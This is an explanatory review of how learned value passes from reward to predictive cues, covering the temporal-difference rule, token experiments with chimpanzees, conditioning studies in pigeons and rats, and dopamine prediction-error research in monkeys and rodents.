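# How learned value passes from reward to the things that predict it

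## Reward, prediction and learned value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. Animals do it, and computer programs have done it since the 1950s. In both, reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Sights, sounds, places and objects that reliably come before reward also tend to acquire value of their own, and an animal may then work for them much as it works for food. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a mathematical account of how this could happen, used both to train programs and to model how animals learn.

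Reward shapes much of what people learn to do, through some signal in the brain that marks an outcome as good. Yet people say they want money, music, or a house on a particular stretch of coast, and seldom say they want the signal. Learning from reward has led them to care about things in the world, many of which meant nothing to them at first. One possible explanation is that value passes backwards from reward to whatever predicts it, and that people end up wanting the predictors.

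### Terms

Much confusion about reward comes from using the same word for food, the learner's response to it and the learner's expectation of it. A *primary reward* is an outcome, such as food, that produces a reward signal without prior learning. The *reward signal* is the quantity inside the learner that drives learning. In a program, the signal is a number the program receives at each step, and the programmer decides which events produce it.

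A *secondary reinforcer*, or conditioned reinforcer, is a once neutral stimulus that an animal will work for because it has been paired with reward. Money is the usual human example. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, describes it as a second-order predictor of things people want anyway, such as food and shelter. That is plausible, but money is a poor test of the idea. Because money still buys food and shelter, we can't tell whether it would keep its learned value if it stopped buying them.

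*Value* is the learner's estimate of the total future reward, discounted for delay, that follows from a state (the situation the learner is in) or an action. The entrance of a maze has value for a rat if cheese usually follows, even though there is no cheese at the entrance.

A *cached value* is a stored value that the learner can use without recalling which outcome it came from. A *model-free* learner chooses by cached values, without predicting specific outcomes. A *model-based* learner predicts the outcomes of its actions and evaluates them at the time of choice. For example, a model-free rat turns left because turning left has the higher cached value, while a model-based rat turns left because it expects cheese there and currently wants cheese. The two rats can behave identically for a long time.

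*Extinction* is the procedure of presenting a cue, or allowing an action, without the reward that used to follow. The term applies however quickly the animal stops responding, and even if it never stops.

### From prediction error to the TD rule

The TD rule grew out of a simpler one. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog heard a bell before receiving meat powder, and after enough repetitions it salivated to the bell alone. *Value Learning through Reinforcement* (Daw and Tobler, 2014) describes the popular view that such learning is driven by a *prediction error*, the reward the animal gets minus the reward it expected. After each trial, the animal shifts its expectation some fraction of the way towards the reward it got. The new expectation is then a weighted average of the latest reward and the old expectation, and the influence of any one reward fades exponentially as later ones arrive.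 If meat powder follows the bell on a random half of trials, the expectation climbs unevenly and then fluctuates around half the value of the meat powder.

A stimulus that comes before food gains little value if something else already predicts the food. If a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light alongside the bell, the dog learns little about the light, even though food reliably follows it. Psychologists call this blocking. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains it by adding together the predictions from all the stimuli present. The bell already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error left from which the light could gain value.

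The Rescorla–Wagner model also fails to explain second-order conditioning, which matters more for learned value. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a bell predicts food, then hears a click followed by the bell, with no food. Daw and Tobler note that the animal can come to salivate to the click, even though the click has never preceded food. The model predicts that this shouldn't happen. Suppose the bell's value starts at 1 and the click's at 0, and each changes by half the error on every trial. On the first trial without food, the combined prediction is 1 and the reward is 0, so the error is −1 and the click's value falls to −0.5. Animals instead learn that "a predictor of a predictor is also a predictor", in the words of *Classical Conditioning IV*, a set of Princeton University course slides.

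Temporal-difference learning deals with this by changing what counts as a surprise. The error now includes the value of the situation that the learner has just moved into:

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × TD error

The symbols mean the following.

- s is the present state and s′ is the state that comes next.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's current estimates of the value of those states.
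- r is the reward signal that arrives on the step from s to s′. On most steps it is zero.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards that lie further off. Niv points out that exponential discounting amounts to a constant interest rate, or to a constant chance per step that the whole business ends. With γ = 0.9 that chance is one in ten.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, also between 0 and 1. It sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once.
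- The arrow means "replace the old estimate with this".

The rule follows from the definition of value. The value of a state is the expected sum of the reward now, plus γ times the next reward, plus γ² times the one after, and so on. Every term after the first contains a factor of γ, and taking that factor out leaves the value of the next state. Correct values must therefore satisfy V(s) = r + γV(s′) on average. The TD error is the gap between the two sides when the estimates don't satisfy this equation. Calculating the gap exactly would require knowing the probability of each reward and each next state. As Niv explains, a model-free learner doesn't need these probabilities because it treats whatever just happened as a sample. If the learning rate gradually shrinks, the estimates approach the true values over many visits.

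A temporal-difference (TD) learner corrects one prediction using a later one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

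Sutton also argues that learning this way can be better than waiting for the final result. Suppose long experience shows that a board-game position is bad, with nine losses for every win. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. A learner that uses only final results will credit the new position with a win, while a TD learner will rate it as poor because it led to a bad position, and the TD learner will usually be right. So there is a sound statistical reason to base a state's value on the states that follow it, whether or not animals learn this way.

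### A light, a tone and food

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then food arrives. The food is worth 1 and the trial ends there. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate α be 0.5, with the values of the light and the tone both starting at 0. In each trial, the learner updates the light's value when the tone sounds, then updates the tone's value when the food arrives.

On the first trial, the light leads to a tone that has no value yet, so the light's error is 0 and its value stays at 0. The tone leads to food, so the tone's error is 1 and its value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the light leads to a tone with a value of 0.5, so the light's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its value rises to 0.225. The table gives the first three trials, the values at which learning settles, and what happens if the experimenter then withholds the food.

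| | Light | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| After trial 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After trial 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After trial 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit of training | 0.9 | 1 |
| After 1 trial without food | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After 2 trials without food | 0.675 | 0.25 |

The light is never paired directly with the food, so it gains all its value from the tone. Its value lags the tone's by one trial and ends lower because the light is one step further from the reward.

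Once training is complete, the light predicts the tone and the tone predicts the food, so neither the tone nor the food produces an error. Only the light, if it comes on at unpredictable moments, still produces a positive error. Dopamine neurons similarly come to respond to the earliest cue for a reward.

When the food is removed, the tone's value drops to 0.5 on the first trial, but the light's value stays at 0.9 because the tone was still worth 1 when the learner moved from light to tone. For a while the light is worth more than the tone, so a learner that chose by these values would prefer the light, even though it leads only to a tone that leads to nothing. The light's value has begun to fall by the second trial, and after ten trials without food it is about 0.01. The light loses value on the same schedule on which it gained it. The Princeton slides make the general point by equating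 the learning rate with a forgetting rate.

Under this rule, transferred value outlasts the reward for a while but eventually disappears. The delay depends on the version of the rule. Sutton's paper describes a family of methods, TD(λ), in which each error also corrects the predictions made at earlier steps, and λ sets how quickly that correction fades with each step back. With λ at its maximum of 1, the light's value in this example would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 on the first trial without food.

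The rule also handles second-order conditioning. Suppose the tone alone is paired with food until its value is 1, and the light is then presented followed by the tone, with no food. The light's value rises from 0 to 0.45 on the first trial, stays at 0.45 on the second, and drops to about 0.34 on the third as the tone loses value. The light gains value without ever preceding food, and then loses it. Anyone who explains a lasting human attachment this way must also explain what maintains the value of whatever plays the tone's role, or what stops the learner from updating.

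### From animal psychology to learning programs

Psychologists proposed secondary reinforcement well before the TD rule. They needed it to explain how animals learn when reward comes late. If a rat makes ten turns before finding food, something has to strengthen the early turns, and cues along the way could do so if they have themselves become rewarding.

Programs also have to work out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit for a win. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this the credit-assignment problem. In 1961 he sketched a solution taken directly from animal psychology. His imagined machine had an extra component that learned which outside signals tended to go with reward from its trainer, and then issued the reward itself whenever those signals appeared. If those signals could in turn make other signals rewarding, the machine might handle long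 chains of subproblems and eventually do without the trainer. Minsky also saw a risk that the values of such an independent machine might drift in an unhelpful direction.

Arthur Samuel had by then built something similar for a different reason. His 1959 checkers program scored board positions and adjusted the score of the current position toward the scores of positions expected later in the game. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this backing-up process a key feature of TD algorithms, and Sutton describes the program as the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. But Samuel was following Claude Shannon's proposals for computer chess and did not mention animals, and it was Minsky who connected Samuel's method to animal learning.

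Richard Sutton came to the rule from psychology. Barto, who supervised his doctorate, recalls that their work began in the late 1970s with the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons are hedonists which seek a local version of pleasure. To test it, they went back to theories of animal learning, and the resemblance to Samuel's program became fully clear only later. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole. The only outside signal was a penalty when the pole fell. One part of the program, the critic, learned to predict that penalty by a TD rule, and *changes* in its prediction gave the other part, the actor, immediate feedback on whether its last move had been good. This is an example of secondary reinforcement, because a dangerous tilt came to act as a penalty in the actor's learning before the pole fell.

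Sutton and his colleagues built the rule partly to reproduce what psychologists already knew about conditioning, so its success with second-order conditioning is weaker evidence than it looks. Findings that nobody had in mind when the rule was written are a harder test.

### Three questions about learned value

The claim that people and animals want things because those things once led to reward combines three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

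To show that value transfers from a reward to a cue that predicts it, an experimenter has to find that an animal will work for the cue alone. Even then, the cue might only signal that food is coming, or it might attract attention without having any value itself.

In the worked example, transferred value disappears within a few trials. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that some motives persist for years after their original reward has gone, which he called functional autonomy. If he is right, either something else still maintains those motives or this simple rule is incomplete.

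The equations assign value to states, and a state is whatever the learner's internal description of its situation distinguishes. "The tone" was shorthand for such a state. A rat might register the tone as a sound, as a sound in a certain corner, or only as the moment before food, and the same stored value would lead it towards different things in each case. The rule also allows for a learner whose description of its situation includes the reward signal. For that learner, the signal could acquire value in the same way as the tone.

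## Chimpanzees and rats that work for tokens and signals

The simplest test of whether a cue has gained value is whether an animal will work for it. John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, tried this with six young chimpanzees and poker chips in a study published in 1936. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, describes a vending machine that delivered one grape for each white chip a chimpanzee put in the slot. At first the chimpanzees found the chips less interesting than toys, but once they had learned to buy grapes with them, they scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another.

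Wolfe then had the chimpanzees, which had learned to lift a weighted handle for grapes, lift it for chips instead, and they worked just as readily. Moos, a six-year-old male, collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an eighteen-pound handle. Wolfe also tried brass slugs, which fitted the vending machine but got them nothing. At first the chimpanzees grabbed slugs and chips alike, but within a few days they ignored the slugs. They also did no work when the machine delivered only slugs, so they weren't simply fond of collecting small discs.

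After reading of Wolfe's work, another psychologist tested a monkey named Trader, who was less selective. He sometimes handed over chips that bought only bread, which he wouldn't eat, or chips that bought nothing, usually just after filling up on his favourite food. Natural History suggests that he liked trading for its own sake. If so, the activity itself had gained value. But trading in general still brought him food, so he may just have become careless about colours when he was full.

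Some of Wolfe's chimpanzees were more willing than others to work for chips they couldn't spend right away. Velt worked hard when he could spend each chip at once, but stopped when he had to hold his earnings for an hour. Moos and Bimba kept earning chips they couldn't spend until the next day. Beran and Parrish (2021), in *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, argue that an animal that trades in a token as soon as it gets one may only be showing a conditioned response, while saving tokens for later is closer to how people use money.

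In 1937 John Cowles used tokens to teach chimpanzees new tasks, such as which of two boxes to choose. The chimpanzees had to collect a number of tokens before exchanging them for food. They learned almost as well for these tokens as for food, and better than for tokens they couldn't exchange. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food they can exchange it for. Some writers saw the use of tokens as a sign of symbolic thought. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the time, recalls in *Cumulative Record* that he trained a rat to do something similar, to show that ordinary reinforcement could explain the behaviour.

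These experiments have the same weakness as the example of money, because the tokens could be exchanged for food throughout. The chimpanzees may have wanted the chips only for what they expected to get with them. Some of their choices look like planning. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which Wolfe's chimpanzees chose between chips for water and chips for peanuts, after 16 hours without one or the other. They generally took the water chips when thirsty and the peanut chips when hungry. If each chip had a single cached value, they would have preferred the same chip in both states. A model-free learner could still make these choices by storing one value for each chip when hungry and another when thirsty. Wolfe switched the deprivation every two days, which gave the animals some chance to learn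 both.

A chimpanzee named Bula did something harder to explain this way. She was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor. She edged around it, picked up a yellow chip, which bought a ride back to her home cage, put it in a slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back. She probably expected the chip to get her out of the room. It seems unlikely that she had learned a separate value for yellow chips in the presence of rats. This is only a magazine anecdote, but it illustrates how an animal could want a token that has no cached value.

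Other primates seem to plan less well with tokens. Beran and Parrish describe an experiment in which ten capuchin monkeys chose between one token worth three pieces of food and up to five tokens worth one piece each. Only four chose whichever option was worth more food. Four others kept choosing the three-piece token even when the alternative was four or five one-piece tokens, as though they compared the value of single tokens without adding them up.

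DeFulio and colleagues made tokens more like money by letting pigeons exchange some of them for either food or water. Skinner had argued that such general tokens should be stronger and more durable reinforcers, because the animal is likely to want at least one of the things it can get for them. Thirsty pigeons did produce more general tokens than tokens they could exchange only for water or only for food. But the general tokens could always be exchanged, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept their value after exchange stopped.

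### Working for the cue alone

To separate a cue's own value from that of the food it predicts, an experimenter has to stop the food. In 1938, B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a lever for food that arrived with a click, then withheld the food. The rats kept pressing for longer if the lever still clicked than if it was silent. But the click also kept conditions more like those in training, so the rats may just have taken longer to detect the change.

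The new-response test avoids this problem. The experimenter first pairs a cue with food while there is no lever in the box, then adds a lever that produces only the cue. If the rat learns to press, food can't have reinforced the pressing, because food has never followed a press. A second lever usually produces a control cue that never came before food. If the rat prefers the first lever, restlessness or a liking for making noises can't alone explain its pressing.

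The rat might still press because it expects the cue to bring food. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) made this less likely by taking the food port out of the box during the test. They also point to stronger evidence from *devaluation*, which means making an outcome less attractive without retraining the actions or cues that lead to it. In earlier experiments, rats learned to press for a food cue even after experimenters had paired the food with illness. A rat that pressed to get the food should lose interest once the food makes it sick, but a value cached in the cue would survive. They note that expecting a particular food can sometimes support this kind of pressing too. An animal can therefore pass the new-response test without relying on cached value alone.

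### After the food stops

Rats usually quickly stop pressing for a cue, because each press that produces the cue is also an extinction trial and reduces the value that the test measures.

In 1957 Donald Zimmerman found a way to make the pressing last much longer. He taught thirsty rats that water followed a buzzer, then withheld the water more and more often until it followed only about one buzzer in ten. After that he stopped the water entirely and gave the rats a bar that sounded the buzzer on some presses. The rats kept pressing over repeated sessions, in some cases well over a thousand times.

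These totals exaggerate how long the buzzer kept its value. If one press in twenty sounds the buzzer, a thousand presses produce only fifty buzzers without water. The rats were also used to buzzers that brought nothing. When water follows a random one buzzer in ten, the chance of ten buzzers in a row without water is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A rat with that history has little reason to conclude after ten such buzzers that the water has stopped, whereas for a rat that has always received water, even one is unusual.

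The simple TD rule doesn't explain Zimmerman's result. With a fixed learning rate, a cue loses the same fraction of its value on every trial without reward, however it was trained. A buzzer that had brought water one time in ten would start extinction with about a tenth of the value of a buzzer that had always brought water, and that ratio would stay the same throughout extinction. The rule therefore predicts that Zimmerman's training would make the buzzer a weaker reinforcer from start to finish. Explaining why the rats persisted requires adding something to the model, such as a way for the rat to infer whether its circumstances have changed.

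An animal may also persist because of a reward that the experimenter has overlooked. In a second study, in 1959, Zimmerman's rats kept pressing a bar for a long time to open the door of a start box and enter a runway where they had once found food. In a 1962 follow-up, Edward Wike and colleagues pointed to the reward value of getting out of the box. If rats like leaving a small box anyway, their pressing is poor evidence that the runway still has value it gained from the food.

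### Value or signpost

Some psychologists doubt that cues reinforce behaviour at all. They think a cue works like a signpost that shows the animal where or when it can find food, and that the animal follows it because it wants the food.

Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, produced some of the best evidence against this. Pigeons pecked a centre key that delivered food in some periods and not in others, and normally nothing showed which kind of period it was. The birds could peck either of two side keys to turn on a light that appeared only during the periods with food. The experimenters varied how often each side key produced the light while leaving the rate of food unchanged. The pigeons divided their pecks between the side keys roughly in proportion to how often each produced the light. The light worked like food in this respect,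 since pigeons divide their pecks between two sources of food in much the same way, a regularity known as the matching law.

The result is a problem for *delay-reduction theory*, which holds that a cue reinforces behaviour to the extent that it marks a shorter wait for food. If the wait averages 60 seconds and a light comes on when 20 seconds remain, the light's strength as a reinforcer depends on the 40-second difference. The theory has no term for how often the light appears when the rate of food stays the same. However, the pigeons in this experiment could also use the light to tell when the centre key was worth pecking, so they could have wanted it as guidance, as the signpost account would predict.

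There is also evidence that adding cues doesn't make an option more attractive. In a standard procedure, a pigeon chooses between two keys, each leading to a waiting period that ends with food. An experimenter can add food-related cues to one of the waits. According to *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review of this research, pigeons don't prefer the option with more cues, and if anything they prefer the other one. This is unsurprising, according to the review, because the extra cues don't make the food arrive any sooner.

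The pigeons did not prefer the option with more cues, which is evidence against the idea that each cue is a small reward in itself. The finding is consistent with the TD account of learned value, because the TD rule counts only the reward still to come, so adding cues to the same wait does not increase the total.

Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, tested the signpost account in a different way. Their pigeons worked through sequences of three stages, each with its own signal. In some phases of the experiment, the middle signal showed for certain whether the sequence would end in food. The overall chance of food and the time to food were the same as in the other phases, but the birds pecked more in the first stage when the middle signal was informative. Three of the four birds pecked faster in the first stage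 than in the last, even though the last stage was nearest the food. Bell and Williams conclude that the middle signal had become a powerful reinforcer and that no account based only on relative time to food can explain the result. A signpost account that also included the probability of food might explain it better.

Timothy Shahan, who led the 2006 experiment, later moved towards the signpost view. His main evidence in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (2010) is *resistance to change*, which is how well a behaviour holds up when the experimenter disrupts it, for instance by feeding the animal beforehand. Behaviour that earns more food resists disruption better. If cues strengthened behaviour as food does, behaviour that earned more or better cues should also resist disruption better, but it doesn't appear to. This is a serious objection to the idea that cues and food strengthen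 behaviour by the same process. It is less of a problem for the TD account, in which value determines what the animal chooses and the equations contain no separate quantity for resistance to disruption.

It is also unclear how far the pigeon results apply to people. Morris, Vollmer and Dallery (2023), in *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement*, looked for the same matching in human volunteers. Even in the group that showed the most matching, choices followed the rate of the cue much less closely than the pigeons' had.

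### A cue that predicts food but isn't worth working for

A better test of the two accounts would use a cue that signals food but has never come before anything the animal valued at the time. Sharpe and colleagues created such a cue by *sensory preconditioning*, in which the animal learns that one neutral cue leads to another before either is linked to food.

In the first experiment, 22 rats heard a noise followed by a tone twelve times, without food. Over the next four days, the tone came before sucrose pellets. A rat could now expect food after the noise only by combining the two things it had learned. The rats also heard a matching pair of control sounds that never led to food. The experimenters varied which sounds played which role. In the new-response test, the rats pressed no more for the noise than for its control, though they readily pressed for the tone.

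The rats had learned to connect the noise with food, even though they wouldn't work to hear it. When the experimenters took out the levers and put back the food port, the rats spent more time in the port during the noise than during its control.

The second experiment used 15 other rats and reversed the order of training, a procedure called second-order conditioning. The rats first heard the tone before getting sucrose, and later heard the noise before the tone. The noise again never came directly before food, but this time the rats pressed for it about as much as for the tone.

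| Cue | Rats look for food when they hear it | Rats press a lever to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, directly before sucrose | Yes | Yes |
| Noise, paired with the tone after the tone had value | Yes | Yes |
| Noise, paired with the tone before the tone had value | Yes | No |

The TD rule predicts this pattern of lever pressing. Under the rule, the noise can gain value only when it occurs with the tone, and only from the value the tone has at that time. In the first experiment, the tone had no value yet when the two were paired, and the rats didn't hear the noise while the tone was gaining value. The noise therefore gained no value, because the rule doesn't recalculate a cached value when the animal learns something new about the world.

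The pattern is harder to explain if cues are only signposts, because the rats used the preconditioned noise as a signpost but wouldn't work for it. It is also odd on a model-based account, since a rat that can work out that the noise leads to the tone and the tone to food might be expected to press for the noise as a step towards food. Sharpe and colleagues speculate that the noise may not automatically call up the value of the food, perhaps because it was never paired with anything that had value at the time.

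The claim that the preconditioned noise has no value is based on finding no difference, but a larger experiment might have detected one. The order of testing probably doesn't explain the result. Both experiments always tested the rats with the noise before the tone, and in the second the rats did press for the noise. The evidence from the second experiment is modest, though, because the main analysis pooled the noise with the tone and no statistical test compared the two experiments directly.

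Other studies suggest that second-order cues hold their value separately from the things that gave it to them. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (2021) describes experiments from 1972 in which Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla used cues for electric shock. After second-order conditioning, they presented the directly trained cue alone until the rats stopped fearing it. The rats still feared the second-order cue just as much. When they did the same after sensory preconditioning, the preconditioned cue lost its effect. In 1975 Peter Holland and Rescorla found that devaluing food reduced rats' responses to the cue that had directly preceded it, but not to the second-order cue. Attempts to repeat the extinction result in people have had mixed success. In rats, at least, a cue can keep its learned value after the thing that gave it that value has lost its own. Under the TD rule,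 as with the light and the tone, this lasts only until the animal meets the two together again.

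## Dopamine responses that move from juice to its cue

Lever pressing can show that a cue has gained value, but not the error that supposedly transferred that value. The leading candidate for that error in the brain is a brief change in the firing of dopamine neurons. These neurons are in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area, and they release dopamine in areas involved in motivation and action, including the nucleus accumbens.

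In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the TD error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate just when the juice should have come.

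The table compares these responses with the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), with the juice worth 1 and no discounting (γ = 1).

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

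Unexpected juice produces an error through r, the reward signal. The light produces an error through V(s′), because the monkey now expects juice, even though none has arrived. When expected juice arrives, V(s) cancels r. If it doesn't arrive, r is zero and subtracting V(s) makes the error negative.

The response to the light matters most for learned value. The Rescorla–Wagner model can explain the other three rows, but it treats each trial as a single event, so it has no prediction error when the light comes on. Under the TD rule, the burst at the light can give value to whatever came before the light, just as the burst at the juice gave value to the light.

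The dip came more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. Schultz and his co-authors modeled this by treating each moment after the light as a separate state with its own value. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such a period.

The match was also looser than the table suggests. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed these responses, and many also fired at new stimuli for the first few presentations. The neurons responded similarly to juice and to a morsel of apple, as expected if the signal carries only the amount of value.

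Later recordings tested the theory quantitatively. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task in which monkeys went through several steps and the chance of reward rose towards the end, so the total reward still to come was highest in the middle of the sequence. The dopamine responses closely followed the TD error across the steps.

### How the burst gets from the juice to the light

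The simplest TD rule corrects only the state the learner has just left. If dopamine neurons follow this rule, their burst should move gradually backwards from the juice to the light as the animal learns. If the juice arrives three steps after the light, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting, the TD errors would be as follows.

| Trial | Light comes on | One step later | Two steps later | Juice arrives |
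|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Limit of training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the wait between the light and the juice were longer, the response to the juice would almost vanish before any response to the light appeared. With a wait of twenty steps, the light would first produce an error on trial 21, when the error at the juice would be less than a millionth of its original size.

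By contrast, in *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning*, Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) found that rats' dopamine cells still responded to a predicted reward early in training, even after they had begun to respond to its cue. Only a TD model with a low learning rate and long-lasting eligibility traces reproduced this accurately.

An eligibility trace is a fading record of which states the learner has recently been in. Each state's trace, e(s), rises to 1 when the learner visits the state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ on every step. Each error corrects all the states that still have a trace:

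V(s) ← V(s) + α × TD error × e(s)

This is the TD(λ) family that Sutton described. With λ at 0.5 in the example above, the first juice raises the value of the moment just before it by 0.5, the one before that by 0.25, and the earliest by 0.125. On the second trial, the light already produces an error of 0.125, while the juice still produces one of 0.5, much as in Pan's rats. With λ at 1, all three moments gain the same amount, and the error moves from the juice to the light without appearing at the moments in between.

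There is some physical evidence for such traces. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment in which researchers activated connections onto neurons in the nucleus accumbens, stimulated dopamine fibres after various delays, and measured whether the connections grew. *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli*, a 2026 experimental paper, proposes that a flash of light leaves a trace in a visual area of the midbrain that reward can act on for less than two seconds. Such a short trace can't explain all learning from delayed reward, because animals can learn to approach something when the reward comes 10 to 60 seconds later, according to *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*. Secondary reinforcers could bridge the longer delays.

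For years, nobody saw the dopamine burst move gradually earlier during learning. *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) then reported this shift in mice, in both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine. In an earlier version of the work, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), mice learned that an odour predicted water, with a longer delay between the two than in the experimenters' previous work. During learning, the peak of the dopamine response before the water moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial, or one second every 250 trials.

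The mice licked in anticipation of the water, and movement can distort this kind of recording. However, the licking peaked almost a second after the dopamine did, and its timing didn't shift consistently with learning. The sensor was also slow, which made small responses spread over time easier to see. In simulations, a slow sensor exaggerated an existing shift but didn't create one in a model whose error jumps straight from reward to cue. The shift is therefore evidence against λ being exactly 1. A λ between 0 and 1 allows both a small moving response and the early cue response that Pan's group found.

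An earlier mouse study, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017), is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Dopamine responses to predicted water fell within a single session, but responses to the odour that predicted it took weeks to develop. The mice learned to expect water much sooner. If the cue response lags so far behind learning, it is a poor measure of how much the animal expects from the cue.

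### Silencing the response to a cue

The burst at a cue might be an error that drives learning, as in the TD account, or it might reflect how much reward the cue predicts. These are easy to confuse because the error at the cue and the predicted reward both increase as the animal learns about the cue.

Experimenters modified the dopamine neurons of sixteen rats so that laser light would silence them. They first trained the rats to expect food after a visual cue, A. In the second-order conditioning test, they then presented A without food, each time after one of two new sounds, C or D. On trials with C, the laser silenced the dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds around the start of A. On trials with D, the laser came on a couple of minutes later, when nothing was happening. The rats later looked for food less during C than during D, so silencing the neurons' burst of activity at A had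 interfered with learning about C.

That result fits both possibilities. Silencing the burst would prevent learning about C if the burst is the error that drives that learning. It would also do so if the burst signals A's value, because silencing it would make A seem worthless, leaving no value for C to gain.

The same rats had already taken a blocking test, in which the two possibilities would produce different results. The experimenters presented A together with a new sound, X or Y, and then gave food. Because A already predicted the food, it should normally block learning about either sound. On trials with X, the laser silenced the burst at the start of A. If the burst carried A's prediction, the food should then have surprised the rats, and they should have learned about X.

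| Test | If the burst is an error | If the burst reports value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | Less learning about C than D | Less learning about C than D | Less learning about C |
| Blocking | X blocked as much as Y | More learning about X than Y | X blocked as much as Y |

The rats learned equally little about X and Y. They learned more about a control sound that had been presented with a cue that didn't predict food. The dopamine burst at A therefore seems to work as a prediction error, and the brain must hold A's prediction somewhere else.

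This experiment is the most direct evidence that a learned cue can drive new learning through dopamine. The statistical support for the second-order effect is modest (p = 0.03 on what appears to be a one-sided test), although a separate group of rats gave the same result. The experimenters measured time at the food port, and as with the preconditioned noise, this doesn't show that a sound has value of its own. So we can't tell from the experiment whether dopamine passed A's value to C or only taught the rats that C leads to A.

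### Learning that adds no value

Several of the same researchers tested this directly in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020). They used light to activate dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues with no connection to food.

The first experiment used blocking again. Rats learned that cue A led to sound X, then heard a new sound, C, together with A before X. Normally they would learn little about C. The experimenters activated the dopamine neurons for one second at the start of X, as though X were an unexpected reward. For a comparison sound, D, they activated the neurons between trials. They then paired X with sucrose over four days.

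If the artificial burst was a TD error, it should have given C value of its own. But when the rats could press levers for C and D, they pressed as little for C as for D, though they readily pressed for X. They had still learned something about C, because they spent more time at the food port during C than during D. The burst had caused them to learn that C leads to X, but it had not made C worth working for.

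The burst may have been too weak or too infrequent to give C value, since there were only eight stimulated trials. Sharpe and her co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with simpler training and twelve stimulated trials. They played one sound followed by another, and made dopamine neurons fire at the start of the second. Again, the rats wouldn't press for the first sound.

They also no longer looked for food more during that sound than during a control sound. Rats that have heard such a pair 48 times normally respond less than rats that have heard it 12 times, possibly because they come to treat the second sound as a different event when it follows the first. The artificial dopamine may therefore have sped up learning. This result alone could also mean that the stimulation disrupted learning, but the first experiment makes that less likely.

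Twelve trials is still not many, but the rats also learned to press a lever that stimulated the same neurons. The stimulation was therefore rewarding and, under the TD rule, should have given value to the cue before it.

Dopamine neurons can also respond to a cue that has had no chance to gain cached value. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum recorded from rats during sensory preconditioning, in which sound A was followed by sound B, and B was later paired with food. When the rats heard A again, 52 probable dopamine neurons fired more to A than to a control sound. Cells that distinguished B more strongly from its control also tended to distinguish A more strongly from its control (a correlation of 0.63).

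The TD rule with cached values can't explain the response to A, but the response fits the error formula if V(s′), the value of the next state, can be inferred as well as stored. In the 2017 lever-pressing experiments, however, rats wouldn't work to hear a sound with the same history as A. A dopamine response to a cue is therefore weak evidence that an animal wants the cue for its own sake.

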